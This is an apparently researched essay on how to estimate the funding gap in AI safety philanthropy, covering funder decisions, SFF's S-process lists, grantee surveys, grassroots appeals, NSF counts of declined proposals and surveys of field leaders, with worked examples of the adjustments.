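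The commenter suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for more money. But an Open Philanthropy employee chaired the fund, and both organizations wanted more separation, so the temporary match replaced the guaranteed grants. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reserve its support for the projects it thought best, and warned donors not to read the match as a strong endorsement. The LTFF's shortage therefore resulted partly from a decision by Open Philanthropy, which could have prevented it.

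A single organisation could be short of both money and staff time. The LTFF's managers said they had always had too little time to assess applications, and that this had become worse in 2023. Open Philanthropy raised its bar after FTX collapsed, which one commenter took as proof that its money was limited too. This was true in the long run, because a foundation that plans to give away a fortune over its founders' lifetimes has to ration the money, even in a year when its staff can't spend the budget.

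### The forecast for 2024

Skoglund and Jona also tried to predict whether the shortage would last. Longview, the philanthropic adviser, told them it knew of roughly $20 million to $100 million in additional AI safety donations that might arrive in 2024, from individuals and from foundations new to the field. They called the estimate very rough. If it was right, 2023 would be an unusually good year to give, because a donor could fill a gap that was about to close.

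Nobody seems to have checked the forecast afterwards, and it is hard to check because "additional" has no stated baseline. McAleese's totals are about $80 million for 2023 and $111.2 million for 2024. The difference is within Longview's range, but the 2024 total includes sources that the 2023 total leaves out. Combined funding from the three funders in both totals (Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF) hardly changed, because Open Philanthropy's increase offset SFF's decrease.

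Two new sources in McAleese's 2024 count, OpenAI's fast grants and the Frontier Model Forum's fund, together gave about $13 million, mostly from companies rather than the donors Longview had in mind. Zhang's Tactical Opportunities Fund is a better match. It had raised more than $10 million by the time of an undated Schmidt Sciences profile, and later more than $30 million, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Longview's own *Frontier AI Fund* only began operating in December 2024. Private gifts could make up the rest, so the low end of the range is plausible, but there is no sign of anything near $100 million.

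The shortage did not close when expected. Fifteen months after Skoglund and Jona made their argument, Todd (2025) wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth. Todd had just helped recommend grants for SFF, which planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, gave over $19 million, and still couldn't fill all the gaps. Like Skoglund and Jona, he expected more donors to arrive and concluded that giving soon could be especially valuable.

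Much more money came later, but the largest increase was at Open Philanthropy itself, which more than doubled its commitments between 2024 and 2025. Skoglund and Jona also cited a thinly traded prediction market that put a 45% chance on a new donor giving at least $50 million a year to longtermist causes by the end of 2024. In Manifund's list of AI safety funders, only Coefficient Giving and Longview gave that much in 2025, and neither was new.

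### A large funder's case for more funders

In early 2025, Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Open Philanthropy had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, but had been too cautious and moved too slowly. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff. He also said that disappointing results from earlier grants had made Open Philanthropy slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Open Philanthropy invited proposals for about $40 million in technical grants, and had money for "substantially more" if the applications were good enough.

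Seven months later the organisation published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), an appeal to other donors. Although it was looking for ways to spend its own money, it argued mainly that there are things Good Ventures' money cannot do, however much of it there is.

One reason is that Good Ventures declines to fund some work that its advisers consider outstanding. The article's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Todd's longer list, from January, included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, programmes for high school students, and organisations linked to the rationality community, which grew up around the website LessWrong. He guessed that groups in these categories could access only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they faced a bar 1.5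 to 3 times higher in SFF's round.

A second problem is that the source of money matters in politics. A think tank that advises European governments is more credible if it has European donors, and a right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre ones. Many organisations also want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures. Suppose a group plans to spend $4 million and will take no more than half of its funding from Good Ventures. If other donors give only $1 million, the group can accept only $1 million from Good Ventures and ends up $2 million short, even though Good Ventures would give more. Each extra dollar from another donor then lets the group accept about one more from Good Ventures.

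Coefficient Giving adds that independent funders can correct its mistakes. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making technical safety grants while Coefficient Giving's own programme was still small. This is more convincing than the usual praise of diversity among funders, because it names a mistake and a funder that did better.

The article's most important figure is that Coefficient Giving can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last and least valuable grants it makes. This implies an above-bar gap, where projects well above Good Ventures' bar lack money, but the gap could be $5 million or $500 million. Todd's list of possible grants gives some sense of the scale, as he thought it roughly showed the minimum one could achieve with another $10 million.

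Matching could account for part of the multiplier. Let *v* be the value of a dollar to some group, where 1 is the value of Good Ventures' marginal dollar. An outside donor gives $1 and unlocks $1 from Good Ventures, which would otherwise have done 1 unit of good elsewhere. The donor's contribution is then worth

2*v* − 1.

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the donation is worth 1, so the match adds nothing. If *v* is 1.5 the donation is worth 2, and if *v* is 3 it is worth 5. The multiplier can therefore range from 2 to 5 even if the projects are only 1.5 to 3 times as good as the marginal grant. (Todd's estimate of the higher bar has the same range, but this is probably a coincidence, because his estimate concerned groups that Good Ventures was mostly not funding.) For projects that Good Ventures won't fund at all, a donation brings in no matching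 money, so the whole multiplier has to come from the projects' quality.

The article also argues that the field needs more money overall, which is a claim about a needs-based gap. Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimates was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Taken literally, that ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, at least four times McAleese's total for 2024. Using McAleese's narrower count would make the ratio larger, but a ratio can't show how much money either problem needs. Climate philanthropy could also be too small, or AI safety might have fewer good ways to spend money.

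Coefficient Giving is better placed than almost anyone to know which projects lack money. It had worked in the field for ten years, advised more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and knew which of its recommendations Good Ventures had declined. Outsiders can't check the multiplier because they can't see the grants it is based on.

Coefficient Giving also had an interest in attracting donors. Its newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025), credits the article to Berger and Liz Givens, who worked with other donors as director of partnerships. In the article, they invite anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. In March, Berger had called working with more donors a top priority for 2025 and said Open Philanthropy typically advised people looking to give $1 million or more. Donors other than Good Ventures provided about 15% of the money the organization raised or directed in 2024,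 across all causes. Coefficient Giving reports that the amount from these donors more than doubled in 2025.

The article also refers donors to other advisers, including Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which suggests that the organisation behind it isn't interested only in its own growth. But Longview isn't fully independent. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of almost $16 million for its operating costs in 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)*. Todd's account better supports the claim that Good Ventures leaves good projects unfunded, because he was advising a different funder and named many of the groups nine months before Coefficient Giving made its appeal.

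## What organisations say they lack

Organisations know their own budgets better than grantmakers do, so some people have looked for the funding gap using information from them. A European fund surveyed its grantees in early 2023. After reading applications to SFF in 2024, Todd listed groups that could use more money. In November 2026, several grassroots groups wrote their own entries for a joint appeal. All these organisations stood to gain from appearing short of money, although some also had reasons to play down their troubles.

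### A funder surveys its own grantees

The survey is part of the European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The Fund pools money from foundations (14 at the time) and gives it to civil society groups that work on AI. In February 2023 it asked its 30 grantees about their finances. It also interviewed staff at 11 European foundations outside the Fund and at the MacArthur Foundation in the United States.

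This work overlaps only partly with AI safety. The grantees mostly defend fundamental rights, social justice and the communities that AI systems affect, for instance through biased automated decisions. The Fund regards some of AI safety's money as a problem and complains of a "flood of Silicon Valley money into effective altruism". It also worries that policymakers mistake the views of the Future of Life Institute for those of civil society. In most counts of AI safety funding, a grant to that institute would fill a gap, but the Fund would see it as strengthening a rival. Adding the shortages in this survey to an estimate for AI safety would therefore be a mistake.

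Answering was voluntary. The Fund promised not to share the answers outside its own team, even with the foundations that finance it, because grantees feared that talking openly about fundraising would hurt their chances of getting grants. It didn't prescribe a format, to save grantees work, so the answers are hard to compare. The Fund also noted that many more organisations wanted to work on AI than it was funding, and that the survey did not cover their needs.

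The survey's answers were probably biased in both directions. Grantees worried about looking unstable may have hidden how close they were to running out of money. But the funder asking the questions would later decide whether to renew their grants, which gave them a reason to stress how much they depended on it. The survey also covered only organisations that had at least one funder, which probably made the field look better off than it was.

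Many grantees said they would have to cut their AI work sharply or stop it if they got no further funding after their current grants ended. Even well-established groups such as EDRi, a digital rights network that had recently turned 20, had fairly small budgets. Groups that had come to AI from fields like health, migration or the environment were more financially secure, but might stop working on AI once the Fund's money ran out.

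The grantees named 41 foundations that already supported them, but they relied heavily on three (the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate), especially for core funding, which covers general running costs. Several were worried because some of their funders were reconsidering their funding strategies. Groups working in Germany had more options than those in Spain or Poland, where publishing in the local language made it harder to become known to foundations.

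Grantees most wanted core funding that lasted several years. Some groups with only project grants had to offer staff short, insecure contracts. A single figure for the shortfall would hide this problem, because two groups with the same income can differ greatly in how secure their funding is. One European Union programme offered €16 million across five priorities, with a minimum grant of €75,000, but some grantees didn't apply because it required too much paperwork.

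The interviews suggest why foundations were slow to help. Most of the foundations the Fund spoke to said their main concern was democracy, and could see that AI affected it. But their staff or trustees often thought AI was too technical, or feared that it would distract from existing work. A foundation usually took up AI only when someone inside, such as a programme manager with a computing background, pushed for it.

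The Fund concluded that the field was under-resourced for the scale of its task, but its conclusions give no figure for this needs-based gap. The survey can't establish that the gap exists, because grantees described what they could afford to keep doing, not how much of this work Europe needs. The Fund also had its own reason to find a shortage, since it commissioned the research to learn how to attract more foundations.

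The European AI & Society Fund has since grown. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists 38 organisations that shared €1.8 million, or about €47,000 each. In 2025 the fund had 17 partner foundations and supported 60 organisations. The fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* reports that it has also renewed support for 14 groups for two more years, at an average of about €64,000 each per year. These grants are closer to what grantees had asked for.

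In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation's representative said that American funding for such work had barely changed for a couple of years, and the Fund warned that European funding might reach a limit too. At least some new American money has appeared since. In 2026 Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offered $10 million from ten philanthropies for community-led work on AI in the United States.

### How Todd's list came about

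Todd wrote his list in December 2024 for his own newsletter, and 80,000 Hours republished it the following month. He didn't survey anyone, but he had seen what many organisations were asking for because he had just been one of 12 recommenders in an SFF round, which was expected to distribute $19.86 million of Jaan Tallinn's money. Todd said he wasn't speaking for SFF or Tallinn.

SFF's procedure produces more information about unfunded work than most grant rounds do. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly this value falls as the applicant gets more. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct another dollar. SFF uses all these estimates to determine the grants.

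The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then reran the calculation with a hypothetical extra $5 million, and again with an extra $10 million, and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). It listed an organisation only if its share of the extra money was at least $100,000 or 10% of its basic request. The list for the $10 million scenario has 54 entries totalling about $8.1 million. The remaining $1.9 million or so presumably went to additions too small to list.

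Todd used this as a source of ideas but cautioned that it wasn't very reliable, because recommenders had put less effort into judging grants beyond the actual budget. It also leaves out any group that didn't apply to SFF.

Todd's own suggestions include more than a dozen organisations, but he says how much funding only two of them needed. Non-Trivial, which runs programmes for high school students, had a $1 million funding gap. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had received $250,000 from SFF for its main organisation, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million. The two gaps total $1.75 million.

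Todd describes the other organisations' needs in words rather than figures. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, faced a "major funding shortfall". METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had enough money in the short term, but its computing budget was growing fast. MATS, a research training programme formerly called SERI MATS, could use money to take more fellows, though Todd expected each additional fellow to be worth somewhat less.

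The $10 million in Todd's post is therefore part of his rough lower bound on what more money could achieve, not a total of what these groups lacked. He thought a donor who put in some work could probably beat that bound. It is useful to a donor, but one can't tell from it whether the opportunities would run out after $10 million or $100 million.

The two named gaps also differ in kind. Non-Trivial's $1 million is a budget shortfall, while SecureBio's missing $750,000 is an above-bar gap, based on one evaluator's view of what would have been worth funding. The SFF panel as a whole was less keen. It would have given two SecureBio projects a total of $210,000 from an extra $10 million, and nothing from an extra $5 million. So estimates of an above-bar gap can vary a lot, even among people who have read the same applications.

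The blogger thezvi (2024), another recommender in the round, agreed with Todd in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that good projects were plentiful. In SFF's 2021 round, thezvi had seen few great opportunities and could fund every good one. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, they were consistently better, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. Better applications widen the above-bar gap and expansion plans widen budget shortfalls, so both can easily grow at the same time.

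### Why the listed groups were short

Todd's main explanation was that Good Ventures had stopped funding some kinds of work, such as high school outreach. He added several others that it wasn't funding, or wasn't funding fully:

- Many think tanks outside the United States, of which there were probably more than 20.
- Political campaigns, which foundations cannot legally support.
- Technical safety nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess them.
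- Nuclear security, which was on average less cost-effective than work on AI.
- Work that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its bar, such as most research on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals).

Some of these reasons are better evidence than others that worthwhile work lacked money. If the law stops a foundation from supporting a campaign, the lack of a grant isn't evidence about the campaign's quality. But if Open Philanthropy has looked at a research programme and turned it down, a donor needs some reason to trust Todd's judgment, or their own, over that of Open Philanthropy's staff. Todd argued only that Open Philanthropy "is not infallible", so some of the projects it rejected might still be worth funding.

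He also thought it could easily miss grants to individuals, anything urgent, and new organisations that needed less than $250,000. Smaller donors could find and fund such groups early, then pass the best on to Open Philanthropy. If that worked, the funding gap for any one group would be temporary, although new groups would keep appearing.

### What happened to the groups on the list

One reader replied that the post had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so that they could donate quickly.

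The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round was 76% larger, at $34.92 million. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) again lists groups that would have received more from a bigger budget, this time with an extra $5 million or $15 million. Several of the groups Todd had mentioned were on both lists.

| Organisation | Extra grant if SFF had another $10m in 2024 | Extra grant if SFF had another $15m in 2025 |
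| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $120,000 | $1,210,000 |
| SecureBio | $210,000 | $950,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $290,000 | $840,000 |
| FAR AI | $260,000 | $610,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $640,000 | $290,000 |
| MATS | $440,000 | $220,000 |

METR's share of the hypothetical money rose from about 1% to 8%, which fits Todd's warning about its computing costs. SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the next $5 million in 2025, more than any other organisation, so the later panel came to a view similar to Todd's. Non-Trivial was also on the 2025 list, but would have received only $90,000 of the extra $15 million. Either it had filled most of its $1 million gap by then, or the recommenders thought most of its plans were less valuable than other groups' plans.

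SFF starts its calculation with a hypothetical sum and works out who should get it, so it will have recipients to list in almost any year, however well funded the field is. The second list therefore doesn't show that the shortage continued unchanged. A better test would be whether the last dollar did less good in 2025 than in 2024, but the lists give only dollar amounts.

Funding for some of the neglected categories has improved. Stan reported that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36.6 million for technical safety work in November 2025. Redwood wasn't on Todd's list, but it is a similar organisation to FAR AI, and the grant was almost twice the size of SFF's entire 2024 round. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do, which should suit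 many of the non-American think tanks.

*Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that political action committees (PACs) that favour AI safety had also become a major funding force by October 2026. Leading the Future, an opposing PAC that started with more than $100 million from investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, disclosed no new donations in the previous quarter.

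Todd had guessed that other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. He seems to have been right about technical research and election spending. But the Navigation Fund, one of the new donors he had heard about, apparently never gave what it had announced. New money for high school outreach and the rationality community is also less evident. For example, SFF's 2025 list included two grants to Lightcone, totalling $220,000 in the $15 million scenario.

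By then, some of the people Todd had recommended were preparing for too much money. He had suggested topping up Manifund's regranting programme, and in the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, Manifund's head expected "vast torrents of money" for AI safety soon.

### The appeal from grassroots groups

Even after that money had begun to arrive, some groups said it wasn't reaching them. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) is a round-up of organisations that try to get ordinary people to press for safer or slower AI development. Vael Gates compiled it with an anonymous co-author and published it on 25 November 2026.

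The organisations wrote most of the entries themselves, and nobody independently verified their claims. Gates had also worked full-time in grassroots advocacy and founded one such group, Humans in Control. Gates disclosed all this at the top of the post and said many of its views were lightly held. Groups have more reason to emphasise what they could do with more money, and to omit why earlier funders turned them down, in a public appeal than in the European survey, where grantees answered in confidence.

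Gates believes there is probably only a short time left to slow AI down. Grassroots groups need time to turn money into results, and donors need time to move the money, so funding is useful if it arrives within weeks rather than months. Gates argues that these groups have received far less than other parts of the field and that few people realise it. Gates concludes that grassroots advocacy, along with public communications, is arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential.

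The shortage affects both legal forms that American advocacy groups usually take. Donations to a 501(c)(3) charity are tax-deductible, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but donors get no deduction and many foundations avoid funding it. A group could therefore have enough money for public education but not for a lobbying campaign.

Gates also warns that underfunded groups can develop a "scarcity mindset" and miss chances to be ambitious. This would affect any estimate of the gap based on asking organisations. A group that has been poor for years may plan to spend $300,000 because it can't imagine raising $3 million, and then understate its need by reporting a small shortfall, or none. Confidence might similarly lead thezvi's applicants to overstate their needs.

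Gates's conclusion that grassroots work is neglected depends on how much good the work does, as well as how little money it gets. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the best argument that it could do a lot of good. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of these people treat it as a top priority. Politicians fear public opinion, so if more people cared strongly, governments could become willing to restrain AI companies. Wiblin thinks the public probably has more combined influence than the companies.

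It is still unclear whether the groups need money. Wiblin's suggestions include talking to friends, posting on social media and contacting elected representatives, which cost almost nothing. Money can pay for organisers who get many more people to do these things, but it isn't obvious how many volunteers each organiser brings in. Gates's appeal is for volunteers as well as funding. If a group is mainly short of volunteers, a large grant may achieve less than its budget suggests.

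At first nobody commented on the LessWrong version of Gates's post, so nobody there disputed the shortage. Weiss-Blatt's argument about the donors behind AI advocacy counts against a shortage, and the growth of the pro-safety PACs shows that political work on AI can now attract large sums. But a PAC can spend everything it raises on advertisements for and against candidates and give nothing to local volunteer groups, so advocacy as a whole could be well funded while the groups in Gates's round-up remain poor.

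## Adding stated needs into one figure

Estimating the whole field's funding gap from separate survey answers means adding them up and then correcting the total. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses.

In a hypothetical field of 40 organisations, a compiler asks each one how much more money it could use next year. Twelve answer, and their gaps total $18 million, or $1.5 million each on average. The compiler then has to guess what the other 28 would have reported, take out money that appears twice, and drop the work that isn't good enough.

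| Step | The other 28 are alike | Their average gap is half as large | They have no gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaps that 12 groups report | $18m | $18m | $18m |
| Add the other 28 | $60m | $39m | $18m |
| Remove 30% for overlap | $42m | $27.3m | $12.6m |
| Keep the half that meets the bar | $21m | $13.65m | $6.3m |

The highest result is more than three times the lowest, only because of different guesses about the groups that didn't answer. The 30% and the half are also guesses.

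### Where the corrections go wrong

The list of organisations can be out of date before the survey starts. FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, looked at about 18 AI safety projects in mid-2026 and found that some of their public funding requests were out of date. Timaeus, a research group that had asked for money in 2024, had since merged into Resolution, which received the $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Apart Research had warned in mid-2025 that its funding was about to expire, but was still operating with about four full-time staff. In the first column of the table, each defunct group left on the list adds $1.5 million before the later deductions.

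Adding stated needs also requires every group to answer the same question. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) gives two figures for Balsa, a small American group that works on shipping law and gets advice from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Balsa needs $250,000 to carry on mostly as it is and hire an editor, and $650,000 to grow as fast as it thinks realistic. It usually raises about $100,000 a year, so its shortfall could be $150,000 or $550,000. If half the groups in a survey report what they need to survive and the others report what they need to grow, the total has no clear meaning.

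The error from non-response depends on how many groups are silent and how different they are. If the groups that answer have an average gap of *a*, and the silent ones an average of *s*, then scaling up overstates the average for the whole field by

(share of groups that are silent) × (*a* − *s*).

In the second column, 70% of the groups did not answer, and their average gap is $0.75 million smaller than that of the 12 groups that did. Scaling up from the 12 answers would therefore overstate the average gap by $525,000 and the total for all 40 groups by $21 million ($60 million instead of $39 million). A low response rate would not bias the total if both sets of groups had the same average gap.

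Groups that answer a survey probably differ from those that don't. When the survey comes from a funder, answering it is a bit like applying for a grant, and a group with two years of money saved has less reason to do so. The $60 million is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. But a group about to close may have nobody free to answer, and some of the European fund's grantees feared that talking openly about money would hurt them.

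One large answer can also distort the total. Suppose one of the 12 groups reported $10 million of the $18 million. Scaling up by the average then assumes that the other 28 include two or three more groups like it. If they resemble the remaining 11 instead, the total is about $38 million. Picking seven of the groups that didn't respond at random and following up until they answer would be better than choosing a column. If their average gap were $500,000, the best estimate for the field would be $32 million.

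Overlap arises when two groups both list the full cost of a joint project, or when a group has already raised some of the money elsewhere. A grantmaking.ai listing showed no awards to Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, but FutureSearch found that he had raised about $52,000 on Manifund. A 30% deduction for overlap may be too large for a survey that each group answers once. A total of applications to different funders needs a much larger deduction because, according to Lightcone Commons, applicants often have to approach dozens of funders separately.

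A compiler who looks only for matching answers will miss most of the joint projects. If one of the 12 groups that answered shares a project with another group in the field, and responses are random, the chance that the partner also answered is only 28% (11 in 39). It would be better to ask every group who else is raising money for the same work.

The table has no row for exaggeration, although Lightcone Commons warns that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively. If groups asked for 25% more than they could use, every figure in the bottom row would fall by a fifth, so $21 million would become $16.8 million. Groups are more likely to exaggerate their needs in applications and public appeals. They are more likely to understate them if they worry about looking unstable or, as Gates suggests, have been poor for a long time.

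Itemised budgets help with both. The three hires that separate Balsa's two plans would cost about $380,000, nearly all of the $400,000 difference. A compiler could also check what groups did with past grants, and whether those that received less than they asked for really dropped the work.

Keeping half of the work looks generous if the answers resemble ordinary grant applications. At Lightspeed, the requests that met one evaluator's bar made up 13% to 20% of the money requested. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 16% of projects. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shortlisted 101 of the more than 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project, or about one in eight. Keeping 16% instead of half would change the bottom row of the table to $6.7 million, $4.4 million and $2 million. Established organisations probably do better, since most have already persuaded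 at least one funder.

### Counting good proposals that an agency turned down

A research agency can avoid several of these guesses. It has every application on file, so it doesn't need to scale up its total to account for non-respondents, and reviewers have already rated the proposals.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has published such counts. Its merit review report for 2003 put the total for declined proposals that had scored as high as the average award at about $1.44 billion. In 2019, according to FABBS (2021), a federation of American behavioural and brain science societies, NSF had to decline 4,262 proposals rated "Very Good" or higher, with requests totalling $2.8 billion, or about $660,000 each.

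These estimates of an above-bar gap use reviewers' ratings as the bar, but the bar differs between the two years. The 2003 bar depends on the scores of that year's winners. If NSF had more money and funded weaker proposals, the average award would have a lower score, and more of the remaining proposals could match it. "Very Good" is a steadier standard as long as reviewers don't become more generous. Neither bar measures value per dollar, since a cheap proposal and an expensive one can get the same rating.

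Some of the unfunded work gets money later. *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (Rissi, 2023) reports that NSF funded 26% of proposals in 2021, but that 43% of the people who applied between 2019 and 2021 received funding. According to NSF, lead researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award. Adding up the declined proposals for several years would count many ideas more than once. NSF staff also consider the balance of the whole portfolio, so they may decline a good proposal for reasons other than lack of money.

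The number of proposals can also change quickly. Stimulus money raised NSF's funding rate to 32% in 2009. The next year, NSF (2011) reports, proposals rose about 23% to 55,542, and the funding rate fell to 23%. NSF made 12,996 awards that year, enough to fund about 29% of the previous year's proposals, so more than half of the fall came from the rise in proposals. The stimulus may have encouraged some of the additional proposals, in which case filling a funding gap one year can help create another the next.

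The Alignment Project is the closest equivalent in AI safety. It funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. If those 60 had used all of the £27 million that UK AISI and its partners had available, the average grant would have been £450,000, and funding the other 41 at that average would have cost about £18 million. This is at best a rough ceiling, because shortlisted applicants had only been invited to submit a full application. For a proper count, UK AISI would have to publish the final scores and requested amounts of the proposals it declined, and preferably say which ones found money elsewhere.

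Even NSF may no longer publish this figure regularly. The digest for 2021 has 26 tables, and none shows the number of declined proposals by rating.

### Asking how quickly extra money loses its value

A rating applies to a whole proposal, but an organisation's first $500,000 usually does more good than its fifth $500,000. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* pointed out that the marginal graduate of the MATS training programme is worse than the median one, so people can rate the programme highly without thinking it should get more money.

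SFF's procedure, the S-process, takes this into account with a curve for the value of each applicant's next dollar. Let *x*ᵢ(*b*) be the amount of funding at which applicant *i*'s curve falls to the bar *b*. The cost of all the work that meets the bar is then

*C*(*b*) = *x*₁(*b*) + *x*₂(*b*) + … ,

and subtracting the available money gives the above-bar gap, as before.

As an invented example, suppose the next dollar is worth 10 − 4*x* to group A and 6 − *x* to group B, where *x* is the group's funding in millions of dollars. Donors have $2 million for both groups combined.

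| Bar | A can use | B can use | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $1.5m | $2m | $1.5m |
| 2 | $2m | $4m | $4m |
| 0 | $2.5m | $6m | $6.5m |

A survey of the two groups might produce something like the last row, because neither group has much reason to stop asking for money while more would still do some good.

The result depends heavily on who estimates the curves. If a second evaluator thinks the next dollar is worth only 4 − *x* to group B, B can use nothing at a bar of 4, and the $1.5 million gap disappears.

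The S-process handles such disagreements by letting both evaluators act on their own views, taking turns to give to whichever remaining opportunity they value most, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. A 2021 round had six evaluators and three funders, and according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement*, it favoured projects that at least one evaluator was excited about over projects that all of them agreed on. This is a sensible way to find unusual projects, but it measures a funding gap poorly because the most excited of six evaluators is the most likely to have overrated the project. A compiler should use the median curve or show how much the total varies between evaluators.

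The curves are also least reliable beyond the money available, which is the part that matters most for estimating a gap. SFF's evaluators put less effort into that part, as Todd warned. This has probably become a bigger problem as applicants have grown. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many of that year's good applicants were outgrowing what SFF could support.

Lightcone Commons, which also uses the S-process, could produce regular estimates. Its evaluators can recommend groups that never applied, so its coverage doesn't depend entirely on who fills in a form. In *Apply for funding*, it also deals with some of the overlap in advance by asking groups that submit several applications to make sure all of them would make sense if funded at the same time. Evaluators may publish their order of priorities and how much of each recommendation donors filled. A compiler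 could add up the unfilled amounts, counting each project once even if several evaluators recommended it.

That total would still need a minimum standard for which projects to count. A ranking shows donors which project comes next, but not whether it is good enough to fund. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to keep ranking projects well past the amount of money they expect to direct, so some recommendations will go unfunded in almost any round. Each evaluator would have to mark the point in the ranking below which they would rather save the money, using the same standard every round. Evaluators have a small financial reason to set that point too low, because they earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $20,000 on $1 million.

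### Forecasts at several levels of funding

FutureSearch's forecasts come close to a third method. For each project, FutureSearch estimates the probability of a specific result, usually by the end of 2028, if a donor gives nothing and if the donor gives various amounts. The differences between these probabilities show how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. Suppose a hypothetical project has a 10% chance of success with no donation, 14% with $100,000 and 18% with $500,000. The first $100,000 adds four percentage points and the next $400,000 adds another four, so each dollar of the $400,000 adds a quarter as much on average.

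"Nothing" here usefully means nothing from this particular donor. AI Digest, which runs a public experiment with AI agents, would survive in every scenario because it has other funders. The Center on Long-Term Risk would also continue without more from this donor, but its $400,000 fundraiser was still largely unfilled in late July 2026, and its plans to hire researchers depended heavily on that money. Most lists of stated needs don't distinguish between these cases.

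The forecasts can't yet produce a total for the field, because each project has a different target. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, succeeds if at least ten sitting members of Congress sign one document it organised. Forethought, a research group, needs two official documents from governments or leading AI companies to cite its new work as a basis for action. Someone would have to decide how much good each result does before comparing the projects or setting a minimum standard.

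Many of the targets also require governments or AI companies to publicly credit the work, which they rarely do. For example, several of these governments and companies may already use Transluce's software for examining AI systems, but the forecast counts only organisations that name it in an official evaluation. Money that led to more private use might do a lot of good but barely change the probability. To estimate a gap this way, FutureSearch would need to forecast more direct results of the work, such as whether a tool catches faults that other tests miss, and have evaluators value those results on one scale.

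## Surveys of researchers and field leaders

Researchers and organisation leaders may know which work lacks money even when they aren't seeking funding themselves. They also usually have less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous survey than a group does in a funding appeal. Several teams have polled them since 2021, but mostly about careers, priorities and beliefs.

The early surveys treated money as an obstacle for individuals. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helped newcomers, asked people interested in the field what would help them and why they weren't working in it. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry. The same analysis covers a survey connected with AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Of the 61 respondents, only two planned to seek funding next, while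 most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. This tells us little about the field's finances, because nonprofits also rely on grants to pay for jobs and fellowships.

Of the five later surveys below, only one collected sums of money.

| Who answered | Number | Question closest to the funding gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety experts, 2023 | 19 of 54 invited | What percentage of effective altruism's talent and money should go to AI safety? |
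| Alignment researchers, 2024 | About 125, through an open call | What is neglected in alignment research? |
| Leaders in effective altruism, 2024 | 25 | How large a one-year grant could your organisation use? |
| Technical specialists, 2024–25 | 53 of 515 invited | Would another $10 million over two years bring significant progress in this area? |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Should this area get more or less? |

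### Nineteen experts in 2023

The Meta Coordination Forum is a meeting for leaders of organisations that build the effective altruism community. Before the 2023 forum, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Redwood Research. Nineteen answered. Eight of them worked only on governance, eight only on technical problems, and three on both.

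Justen and colleagues warned that the averages reflect the views of experts well known to the Centre's experienced staff and may not represent the field. Respondents also filled in the survey quickly.

Most of the survey was about talent, infrastructure and ties to effective altruism. Respondents said whether they wanted more or less outreach to each of several professional groups, and the organisers asked them to choose "Much more" for no more than four. Information security experts ranked highest, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) still cites a 2023 survey as evidence that security experts are needed, and describes many sources on the subject as outdated or unreliable.

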